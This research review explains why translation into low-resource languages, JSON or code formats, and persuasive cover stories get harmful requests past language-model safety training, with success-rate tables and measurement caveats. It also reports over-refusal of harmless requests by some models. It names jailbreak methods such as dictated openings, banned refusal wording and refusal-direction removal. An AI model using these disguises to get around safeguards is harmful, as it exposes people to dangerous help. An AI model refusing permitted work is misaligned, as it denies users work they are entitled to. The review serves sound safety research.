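# How translation, structured formats and persuasive framing get harmful requests past a language model's safety training

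## Safety training and three ways of disguising a request

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A jailbreak is a rewritten request that gets an answer the model was trained to withhold. Some jailbreaks need very little rewriting: the user translates the request, asks for the answer as JSON (a notation programs use to exchange labelled data) or computer code, or adds a reason that makes the request look legitimate. It matters whether these three disguises work for the same reason, because gaps in the training data need a different fix from a tendency to help when the model should refuse.

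### How a model learns to refuse

Many developers keep their safety data private, which makes it hard to explain why their models refuse some requests and answer others, according to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026). Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) published the data for every training stage, so anyone can count the safety examples.

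Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. It adjusts the model's internal settings to predict each next token (a word or fragment of a word) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web text, academic papers and other material. Two shorter stages follow, one rich in mathematics and code and the other in long documents. After these stages, the model can process many languages, notations and styles of argument, because all of them occur in the training text. It can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions, let alone refuse to answer them.

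Supervised fine-tuning supplies that habit. Developers collect prompts, attach a good answer to each, and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. For one example the quantity to minimize is

$$-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the example answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to that token after the prompt and the tokens before it. To teach refusal, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains, developers mix ordinary examples with harmful prompts whose example answer is a refusal. In the formula a refusal is an answer like any other. The model learns that a refusal is the likely continuation of prompts resembling the harmful ones in the data, and nothing in the formula fixes how far the resemblance stretches.

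The next stage is preference tuning, in which each prompt is paired with a better and a worse answer and the model learns to favour the better one. For a harmful prompt, the better answer is usually a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model writes its own answers and a checking program or a second model scores them.

Safety prompts make up a small part of the training data for Olmo 3's Instruct models. Three safety collections supply 110,295 of the 2,152,112 fine-tuning prompts (about 5%) and 26,671 of the 259,922 preference prompts (about 10%). The reinforcement-learning prompts cover mathematics, coding, precise instructions and general chat, with no category for safety.

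Other developers do use that last stage for safety. For a long time, OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, which scores an answer from 0 to 1 on both helpfulness and safety, then multiplies the two scores. A clearly unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is, but a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can still score well.

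### Why the safety data is small and narrow

Developers have little reason to add more safety examples, because a small number can be enough and too many can make a model worse. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned an early open model on 20,000 general instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. About 500 to 1,000 safety examples were enough to make its answers much less harmful. With 2,000, the model wrongly refused more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. Safety data can also reduce general performance. When Ettinger and colleagues on the Olmo team tried eight additions to a base mix of fine-tuning data, the safety data gave the lowest average score on general benchmarks, 27.0 compared with 29.0 for the base mix alone.

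A small share of refusals in the training data is enough mainly for requests that resemble the training examples. Bianchi and colleagues also varied the grammar of their safety data, writing the same harmful aims either as questions ("How do I...") or as instructions ("Write a guide to..."). Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instructions. These models were small by later standards, but the change was also small, since only the sentence form differed while the language and topics stayed the same.

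Most safety datasets are in English only. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which this was true of 113 out of 144. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) gives practical reasons. Native speakers willing to write harmful prompts are costly to recruit, machine translation misses local slurs, groups and events, and a well-trained model often refuses to translate or invent the harmful text that a developer needs. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited 20 datasets that include other languages and found that most kinds of gap, in data quality or in access, were worse for Swahili than for French, and worst for Hausa.

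*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) reports that refusal phrases such as "I cannot" almost always appear within the first few tokens of a safe answer. A model trained on such data learns to refuse or comply based on the request alone, and sees few examples of stopping partway through an answer.

Safety data contains some disguised requests. WildGuardMix, one of the three collections in Olmo 3's safety data, has 86,759 training items, which include both direct and adversarial prompts, harmful and harmless, according to *WildGuard* (2024). But no collection of this size can approach the variety of the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) give two explanations of jailbreaks. The first, mismatched generalization, is based on this difference in size and diversity: a model's abilities extend to an input that its safety training does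 not reach. The second is competing objectives, in which the aims of helping and following instructions outweigh the aim of refusing.

### Another language, another notation, another purpose

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attempt with two prompts. The first, $P$, asks for something the model has learned to refuse. The user submits a modified prompt, $P'$, and the attempt succeeds if the model replies with an on-topic answer to $P$. All three disguises seek the same information as $P$, but one changes the language of the request, another its format and the third its framing.

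Translation changes the words of a request but not its notation or apparent purpose. It matters most for low-resource languages, which have little text in the training data, though researchers differ on which languages qualify. Krasnodębska and colleagues count Polish and Czech as low-resource within a set of European languages, while the dataset audit ranks Hausa at the bottom and Swahili in the middle.

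A format change puts the request, or the requested answer, into JSON, code or another formal notation. The words may remain plain English inside a data field or a program comment, but the model seems to be reading or completing a different kind of document.

In persuasive framing, the user writes in ordinary language but adds a reason, a role or an appeal to make the request seem benign or justified. The user might say it is for research or fiction, describe an emergency, or cite an expert. The core request can stay word for word the same while its apparent purpose changes.

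A model should refuse a harmful request whether it is written in English, Hausa or JSON. Framing is harder to judge, because a stated purpose can be true and sometimes ought to change the answer. Yuan and colleagues describe two prompts for the same technical details, one neutral and one slightly more suggestive of harm. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutral prompt in full and refused the other. A model trained to look for intent in the wording can be fooled by anyone who words the same intent differently, but a model that ignored purpose altogether would fail honest users whose work sounds dangerous.

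*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) classifies jailbreaks differently, sorting them into seven families by mechanism. It puts low-resource languages and requests embedded in JSON or code comments in one family, encoding and obfuscation, and puts benign pretexts and persuasion in two others. In the paper's red-teaming exercise, 48 students attacked a small Italian-English model. Attacks succeeded in 15.1% of conversations that used role play, pretexts or fiction, 14.4% of those that used persuasion, 9.4% of those that used encoding and obfuscation, and 6.4% of those that used plain requests. This ranking is rough because many conversations combined several techniques and some tasks were unrelated to harmful information.

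A person who knows the language or notation can read all three disguises and see what the user wants. Machine-optimized suffixes are usually harder to read. A program searches over tokens for a string that makes a model comply when appended to a harmful request, and *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes the typical result as "unintelligible and opaque". Filters that measure how statistically surprising a text is can catch many of these strings. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) notes that newer methods also optimize for fluency, which weakens those filters and makes the suffixes harder to distinguish from readable disguises. Evidence about nonsense strings does not necessarily apply to a translated sentence or a cover story.

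### Counting harmful answers and refusals

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, as judged by a stated method. The judge may be a person, a word-matching rule or, most often in recent work, another language model. The attack success rate should be reported with the share of harmful requests the model refuses, which should be high, and the share of harmless requests it refuses (over-refusal), which should be low.

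The attack success rate and the refusal rate on harmful requests don't always add up to 100%, because a model may instead misunderstand the request, drift off topic or produce gibberish. Wei and colleagues label these outcomes "unclear". The figures below are invented.

| Invented model | Harmful requests: harmful answer | Harmful requests: refusal | Harmful requests: neither | Harmless requests: refusal |
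|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 96% | 2% | 4% |
| B | 2% | 97% | 1% | 60% |
| C | 2% | 25% | 73% | 3% |

Models A, B and C are equally safe if measured only by attack success rate. Model A distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Model B refuses most requests, harmful or not. Model C mostly fails to produce a usable answer, as a weak model might in a language it barely knows, and could become dangerous once its command of the language improved.

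GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, is close to model B. Neuwinger and colleagues tested it on harmful prompts paired with harmless twins built on the same sentence. It gave harmful answers to under 1% of the harmful prompts and refused 32% of the harmless twins on one test set and 45% on another. The true over-refusal rate may be lower, since human raters agreed that a "harmless" twin was harmless only 65% of the time. Rates can also vary a lot with the requests used. In the same tests, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct had an attack success rate of 0% on one set of English prompts and 13.7% on their translations.

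Comparing rates across studies is riskier still. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much success rates depend on the number of tries. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ independent tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. A request that works 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They gave 160 unmodified prompts to an older Llama model, drew 50 answers to each with sampling set to be very random, and counted a success if any of the 50 was harmful. With no disguise, 83% of the prompts succeeded. A study that keeps the best of ten cover stories per request is therefore not comparable with a study that tries one translation.

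Judges also introduce errors. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs. Yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts harmful answers for one system and undercounts them for the other. The test prompts can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activities in one published set and found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

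### Activations and directions

Rates of this kind describe what a model does. To find out whether it detected the harm in a disguised request, researchers look at its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each piece of text. The numbers in a list can serve as coordinates, so each request corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per number, often thousands in all. A direction in that space is a way of changing the numbers in fixed proportions, raising some and lowering others.

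The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations for many harmful requests and subtract the average for many harmless ones. Suppose each request's activations were just two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference, (2, 0), points along the first number, so a new request with a high first number would look harmful. The harmfulness direction is the one that separates harmful from harmless requests in this way, and a request's harmfulness score is how far its activations lie along it.

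The refusal direction is the one whose strength controls whether the model refuses. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe how to find it with the same subtraction, and how removing it from a model's computation disables refusal. With plain requests, the two directions are hard to tell apart because the model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and answers nearly all the harmless ones. Removing a direction does at least show that it affects behaviour. On the team's English test prompts, Llama 3.1 70B gave harmful answers 3% of the time, and a publicly available version without the refusal direction did so 81% of the time.

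A successful jailbreak separates harmfulness from refusal, because the model answers a harmful request. If the request's harmfulness score is low, the disguise probably hid the harm. A high score with a weak refusal signal would suggest that the model detected the harm but something else outweighed it. Both interpretations need care. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), which compares refusals for safety with refusals for lack of knowledge, warns that differences in activations may reflect the order and source of a model's training data. Its experiments therefore use models that learned both kinds of refusal under one protocol.

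### What each kind of evidence can show

Theories of safety training predict which disguises should work and which repairs should help, though a known jailbreak often fits more than one theory. Behavioural experiments test these theories by keeping the request fixed and changing only its language, notation or stated purpose, to measure how much the disguise contributes. However, a harmful answer does not show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. Measuring activations can help distinguish these cases in models whose internals researchers can access.

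Testing fixes also provides evidence about why disguises work. If training a model on refusals in more languages makes it refuse translated requests as often as the originals but does nothing against cover stories, the two disguises probably exploit different weaknesses. A filter that stops both is weaker evidence, because it can block a request without changing how the model handles it. Reports from deployed systems show what people attempt outside the laboratory and what gets past all the safeguards combined, but they usually lack the matched, undisguised requests needed to isolate the effect of the disguise.

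## Theories of why safety training misses a disguised request

Most explanations of jailbreaks start from two failures that Wei and colleagues described in 2023, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. The researchers could not see the training data or internals of the commercial models they studied, so they tested each explanation by using it to design new jailbreaks. They then removed the part that should have mattered and checked whether the jailbreak stopped working.

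### The 2023 experiment

The tests ran in April and May 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The main test set had 32 harmful requests: all 16 from the evaluations in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, and 16 adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data. Developers had used examples like these to guide safety training, so the models should have been well prepared. GPT-4 wrote a second set of 317 requests. The researchers kept only requests that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused when asked plainly, and did not look at the set until they had collected their data, so they could not tune a jailbreak to it.

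The researchers tried 30 methods, including a control that changed nothing, and labelled every answer by hand as harmful and on topic, a refusal, or unclear. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one of the 32 undisguised requests and Claude v1.3 to none. For every request, at least one disguise worked on each model. On the 317 held-out requests, the researchers tried only their three strongest methods, and at least one worked for 96% of requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude v1.3. Most of the 30 methods succeeded on fewer than half of the 32 requests when used alone.

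### Competing objectives

A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims are compatible on most prompts, but a jailbreak can make them conflict by adding harmless-looking instructions that the model would disobey by refusing.

The training objective itself contains the conflict. Wei and colleagues cite the objective for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 builds on. In simplified form, training makes this quantity as large as possible:

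$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The middle term penalises moving the model's probabilities $\pi_\theta$ away from those of $\pi_0$, the model before this stage. The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text $z$, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights. Only the score can favour refusal, and it also rewards helpfulness, so even a perfectly executed training run would trade refusal against the other aims.

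Two of the methods test this idea. The first tells the model to begin its answer with an innocent phrase that a refusal would rarely follow in ordinary text. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the 32 requests with that opening and to 6% with a neutral greeting instead. The second method bans the usual wording of refusals. It worked on 25% of requests with GPT-4 and 16% with Claude v1.3, but on none with either model when the researchers reversed the rules to encourage caution. The two versions in each pair look much alike, so an odd-looking prompt cannot alone explain the difference. However, the numbers are small (22% is seven requests and 6% is two), and Claude v1.3 resisted both versions of the dictated opening.

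### Mismatched generalization

The other explanation is that the safety examples don't cover every notation a model can understand. Instruction tuning carries over to notations that appeared only in its pretraining data, so the model can follow instructions written in them, but refusal may not carry over in the same way.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* describes a related weakness in ordinary safety training, which shows a model labelled examples without the policy behind them. The model has to infer the policy from the examples, and it often misjudges which requests the policy forbids.

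Wei and colleagues tested mismatched generalization with a standard encoding that rewrites text as strings of letters and digits. When both the request and the answer were encoded, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of requests and Claude v1.3 to 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3%, but 91% of its replies were unclear because it could not reliably read the encoding. GPT-4 therefore gained this weakness along with the ability to read the encoding.

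In the ablation, encoding only the request lowered the success rates to 9% for GPT-4 and zero for Claude v1.3, and encoding only the answer lowered them to 6% and 3%. The unfamiliar input is therefore probably not the whole explanation, since encoding the request alone should then have been enough. Wei and colleagues suggest that the beginning of a readable answer helps the model to refuse, and that dictating the opening works for the same reason. Their clearest example of mismatched generalization thus relies partly on an effect that they use to explain competing objectives.

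*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* argues for safety-capability parity, the principle that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that runs on a weaker model cannot flag a request it cannot read. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same warning about users who communicate with a model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor does not understand.

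### Which explanation fits which disguise

The usual explanation is that persuasive framing exploits competing objectives, because a good reason strengthens the case for helping, while translation and format changes exploit mismatched generalization, because they make the request unlike the examples in the safety data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) sorts published jailbreaks in much this way, with low-resource languages and ciphers under mismatched generalization and persuasion under competing objectives. It adds a third cause, lack of robustness, for harmful requests that the safety data covers too thinly, so that small changes in wording get the model to answer. It also has a "mixed" class for jailbreaks that combine causes.

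The 2023 experiment supports this assignment less directly than its influence might suggest. None of the 30 methods simply translated a request into another human language, and most of the framing was role play. The experiment did test asking for the answer as JSON, which worked on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 9% with Claude v1.3. However, Wei and colleagues place JSON under both explanations. They list it among the unusual output formats that safety training may never have covered. They also group it with methods that restrict the style of an answer, and they attribute the success of those methods to competing objectives because a strict format leaves little room for a normal refusal.

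Framing can also seem to work because safety training didn't cover it. Three of the four role-play prompts that the researchers took from a public website worked on at least half of the requests with GPT-4, but none worked on more than 9% with Claude v1.3. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, though it remained vulnerable to other methods. Under two of the four prompts, it also failed to answer a harmless question about a mythical creature, so the training had probably taught it to refuse the role-play prompts themselves as well as the harmful requests.

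Safety training may teach a model to react to particular words instead of harmful meaning. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found this problem in fine-tuning meant to protect AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. The trained models had learned to react to trigger words, and they refused harmless text that contained them. Encoded attacks got past the models 81–86% of the time, and attacks reworded as indirect social appeals did so 73–78% of the time. Both methods worked because they removed the trigger words. Detecting attacks on agents is a different task from refusing a harmful question, but safety data made up of obviously harmful wording could teach the same shortcut.

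### Why a stated purpose is hard to check

Developers can respond to a known disguise by training on it. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, write the goal of such adversarial training as

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}} L\big(f(t(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a request, $y$ is the correct response to it, $L$ measures the model's error, and $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of changes that leave the correct response the same. The model $f$ trains against the most damaging change in the set. Nobody can list every possible change in advance, which limits this method against all disguises. Still, translation and format changes clearly belong in the set, whereas a stated reason may not, because it can change the correct response.

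Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which viral features human antibodies recognize. Whether an answer does harm depends on who is asking and why, and a chat model learns about both only from text the user supplies. An honest researcher and a liar can send exactly the same words, so a model that has only the text to go on must treat them alike, however many examples it trains on.

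An invented example shows how much a stated reason is worth. Suppose 1,000 people send the same borderline request and 20 of them mean harm. If 30% of both groups give a good reason, the reason comes from 294 harmless askers and 6 harmful ones. Of these 300 people, 2% mean harm, the same share as among all 1,000, so the reason has told the model nothing. Now suppose 90% of the harmful askers learn to give it. The reason then comes from 312 people, 18 of whom, or 5.8%, mean harm. In general,

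$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{reason})=\frac{m\,h}{m\,h+(1-m)\,b}$$

where $m$ is the share of askers who mean harm, $h$ is the share of harmful askers who give the reason, and $b$ is the share of harmless askers who give it. Hearing the reason should lower suspicion only while $h$ is smaller than $b$, and people who mean harm can raise $h$ as soon as they find out which reasons work.

Refusing everyone who gives the reason would be crude. Even after the harmful askers have learned to give it, refusing turns away 294 people with honest purposes to stop 18 with harmful ones. If every honest answer does equal good and every misuse equal harm, refusing is better only when one misuse does more than about 16 times as much harm as one honest answer does good. Advice on which cleaning products not to mix would probably fall below that ratio, and help with a weapon that could kill thousands would be far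 above it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, proposes a similar exercise in which the model imagines 1,000 different users sending the same message and chooses its response as a policy for all of them. Some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer, while others are acceptable even if most users have bad intentions. Anthropic accepts that Claude usually cannot verify what people say about themselves, but still wants it to consider the reasons they give, because those reasons can make an innocent reading more or less likely and because someone who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility.

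Some behaviour that looks like a failure of safety training may therefore be what the developer intended. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which four models tried to break into a vulnerable test system. The models were told only that the work was an authorized security test, and none refused. An earlier draft had reported a 42% refusal rate for one model, but an audit traced the supposed refusals to overloaded servers. The paper links the lack of refusals to Wei and colleagues' theory, but the result would be the same if developers simply wanted their models to help professional testers.

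More reasoning does not reveal harmful intent that an attacker has removed from a request. Zaremba and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more computation for reasoning before they answered. On tasks with unambiguous rules, the attacks' success rate mostly fell, often towards zero. But when an attacking program could freely reword harmful requests, it succeeded within a few tries however long the model reasoned. The program usually began by trying changes such as removing any sign of bad intent, and an answer to the reworded request might then not break OpenAI's policy. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result to the scoring, which compared each answer with the original request, and do not count it as a loss of robustness.

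Safety-capability parity has the same limit. A monitor as capable as the model could decode anything the model can, but it still couldn't verify whether the user is a nurse. Wybitul proposes requiring evidence from outside the chat, such as an identity check or a biosafety certificate, before a user can get certain kinds of answer. Wybitul estimates that requiring this for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. However, it would tie sensitive questions to real names and could shut out researchers in countries without the right certificates. Developers can also avoid part of the problem by grading the answer instead of the request, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

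### Whether the explanations predict anything

Both explanations can be tested. If mismatched generalization is right, a disguise should be of little use on a model that cannot read it, and safety training in a new language or notation should lower the attack success rate there. GPT-3.5 Turbo's trouble with the encoding fits the first prediction. So does the finding in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) that models rarely refused requests in ciphers and low-resource languages but gave poorer answers than the low refusal rates would suggest.

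The evidence on added training is mixed. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on safety data in several languages. On one test set, the attack success rate fell from 14.0% to 6.0% in Italian and from 12.7% to 3.8% in Arabic, but it stayed at about 95% in Swahili and rose from 19.7% to 35.9% in Javanese. Neuwinger and colleagues had better results from training in 43 languages, and the benefit transferred to 16 held-out languages. Coverage matters in both studies, but the transfer counts against a strict version of the theory, in which safety doesn't extend beyond the training data.

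Good behaviour may also generalize more broadly. In June 2026 OpenAI tested whether training a model to show good traits such as honesty in some settings would improve its behaviour in others. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*. The benchmarks covered topics such as deception, flattery and health advice, so they provide little evidence about translated or encoded requests.

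The competing-objectives theory, by contrast, predicts that a model that is better at following instructions should give in more often to a well-made disguise, even as it gets better at refusing plain requests. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found this pattern among small models. Those with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, refused plain requests more reliably but gave in more often to one kind of readable jailbreak. The amount of text a model had trained on made no clear difference against a jailbreak spread over several turns. These are correlations across models that differ in many other ways. A more direct test would measure whether a request's harmfulness score stays high despite the framing, as this theory requires.

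Researchers often use "competing objectives" and "mismatched generalization" as labels after a jailbreak has worked. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, found that combining techniques worked better than using one alone and attributed this to mismatched generalization, although some of the techniques were cover stories. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both ideas. It reports that refusal training on some kinds of text did not carry over to others and also conflicted with the model's tendency to continue text coherently. Explanations also differ for attacks that dictate how the model's answer begins. Wei and colleagues attribute them to competing objectives when the user asks for the opening, while Peláez-González and colleagues attribute them to mismatched generalization when someone inserts the opening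 directly into the model's answer.

Wei and colleagues designed jailbreaks from their two principles, and the best of these outperformed the popular ones they tested. This shows that the principles are useful for finding weaknesses. But the strongest designs combined techniques based on both principles, so it is unclear how much each one contributes.

### Whether scale has helped since 2023

Wei and colleagues also predicted that scale alone would not solve the problem. A larger model trained on the same objective would have the same conflict between aims, and safety training would have to cover every new skill the model gained.

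AISI has since used data from a public competition to compare models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks on them succeeded. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes the competition, notes that o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. In a later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the link between capability and robustness was also weak, and it was not statistically significant ($r = -0.31$, $p = 0.3$), although within the Claude family the more capable models were more robust. That contest tested instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, so it bears only indirectly on translation, format and framing.

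Other results suggest that scale offers some protection. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a fairly strong tendency for larger models to resist better ($\rho = -0.64$), but with only seven models it could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.12$). *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested over 600 pairings of attacker and target models and found that attacks succeeded less often as the target became more capable relative to the attacker. A more capable target is therefore harder for a given attacker to break, but attackers can use better models too. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), larger models took between 2.8 and 20 times as much computation to break, depending on the attack, yet the share of successful attacks stayed about the same.

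Scale may help more when combined with safety training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models were not consistently more robust without such training, but needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training. Attackers still gained more than defenders from extra computation at every size tested, though the trend might eventually favour defence. More reasoning time also helped somewhat. When Zaremba and colleagues had 40 people attack o1-preview, a successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest.

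More capable models also lose some accidental protection, because a complicated disguise spoils fewer of their answers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse Claude models performed on five benchmarks under 28 jailbreaks. Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%.

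Overall, the prediction has held up. The clearest gains have come from purpose-built defences. AISI needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse that worked across many requests on one leading system, and over seven hours on another released six months later. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies attributes such gains mainly to targeted investment in separate classifiers and additional training. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for one kind of harmful request, but about 10 minutes for others, where its developer had invested less.

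## Experiments with translated and mixed-language requests

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach tested plain translation, which Wei and colleagues had not included in their experiment earlier that year. GPT-4 answered many translated requests that it refused in English. Researchers still cite the 79% success rate, although newer commercial models resist plain translation much better.

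### GPT-4 in 2023

Yong and colleagues took the 520 harmful English instructions in AdvBench, a public dataset, and used Google Translate to put each one into 12 languages. They sent each translation to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and translated the reply back into English. Human annotators then labelled the reply as harmful, a refusal or unclear. A reply counted as harmful if it encouraged the harmful aim or proposed at least one step towards it.

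Yong and colleagues classed languages as high-, mid- or low-resource using a published taxonomy based on how much labelled and unlabelled text each language has. These are the results for English and seven of the 12 other languages:

| Language | Resource class | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Italian | High | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
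| Hindi | High | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Bengali | Mid | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Scots Gaelic | Low | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | Low | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Hmong | Low | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | Low | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The 79% figure counts a request as a success if it worked in any of the four low-resource languages. Each language alone worked 35% of the time on average. If the four had succeeded independently, at least one would have worked for 84% of requests, so most of the gap between 35% and 79% comes from having four tries. The language groups still differ widely when counted the same way, with success rates of 22% for the mid-resource languages and 11% for the high-resource ones.

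Yong and colleagues attribute the safeguards' failure to mismatched generalization, though they could not see GPT-4's training data and say that their experiment shows how the safeguards fail but doesn't explain why. One of their comparisons suggests that the coverage of safety training matters. When they tried the letters-and-digits encoding that had worked on 34% of Wei and colleagues' requests, it worked on only 0.2% of theirs. The two sets of requests differ, but OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 against the encoding since then without doing the same for Zulu.

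### Why a barely understood language gives little help

GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the requests in Hmong, but only 29% of its replies were harmful. Most of the others were useless because GPT-4 repeated phrases, translated the request into English instead of answering it, or misread a word, for example by taking a computer "script" for a play.

Even some of the replies that counted as harmful may have been of little use. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, repeated one of the published Scots Gaelic examples, which Yong and colleagues had printed only in part. GPT-4 again answered instead of refusing, but its full answers contained only generic advice. Souly and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter score:

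$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and a judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1. A vague answer scores close to 0, although it would pass a test that requires only one relevant step.

By the same formula, the risk is greatest in languages that a model knows well enough to give useful answers but has had little safety training in. In an invented example, a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in a language it knows well, and its remaining answers have an average usefulness of 0.9. The average score is 0.02 × 0.9, or about 0.02. In a language it barely knows, it refuses only 5%, but its answers have an average usefulness of 0.05, so the score is about 0.05. In a language it knows fairly well but has little safety training in, it refuses 40% and its answers have an average usefulness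 of 0.5, so the score is 0.30. If the model then learned the barely known language well enough to reach a usefulness of 0.5, and still refused only 5% of requests, the score there would rise to almost 0.48.

Harmful answers are hard to grade for accuracy, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and measured how much accuracy the models lost. One jailbreak was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili. On the hardest mathematics problems, translation reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by more than 40% relative to its usual 44.5%, which implies that it solved fewer than 27% of the problems after translation.

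Researchers disagree on whether more capable models lose less performance when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues found no consistent improvement between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, but Zhu and colleagues found that the more capable of the newer Claude models lost much less. The two studies used different jailbreaks, so the newer result may not apply to translation.

### Translation alone on newer models

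Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages, using the same 520 AdvBench requests plus 200 from a second benchmark, HarmBench. GPT-4o judged the answers in their original language. Native speakers checked a sample of 100 for every language except Swahili, with agreement scores of 0.70 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that got a harmful answer in English and in the three languages the study classes as low-resource.

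| Model | English | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 44.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.6% | 27.7% | 36.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.7% | 18.7% | 21.7% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 51.9% | 34.8% | 34.0% |

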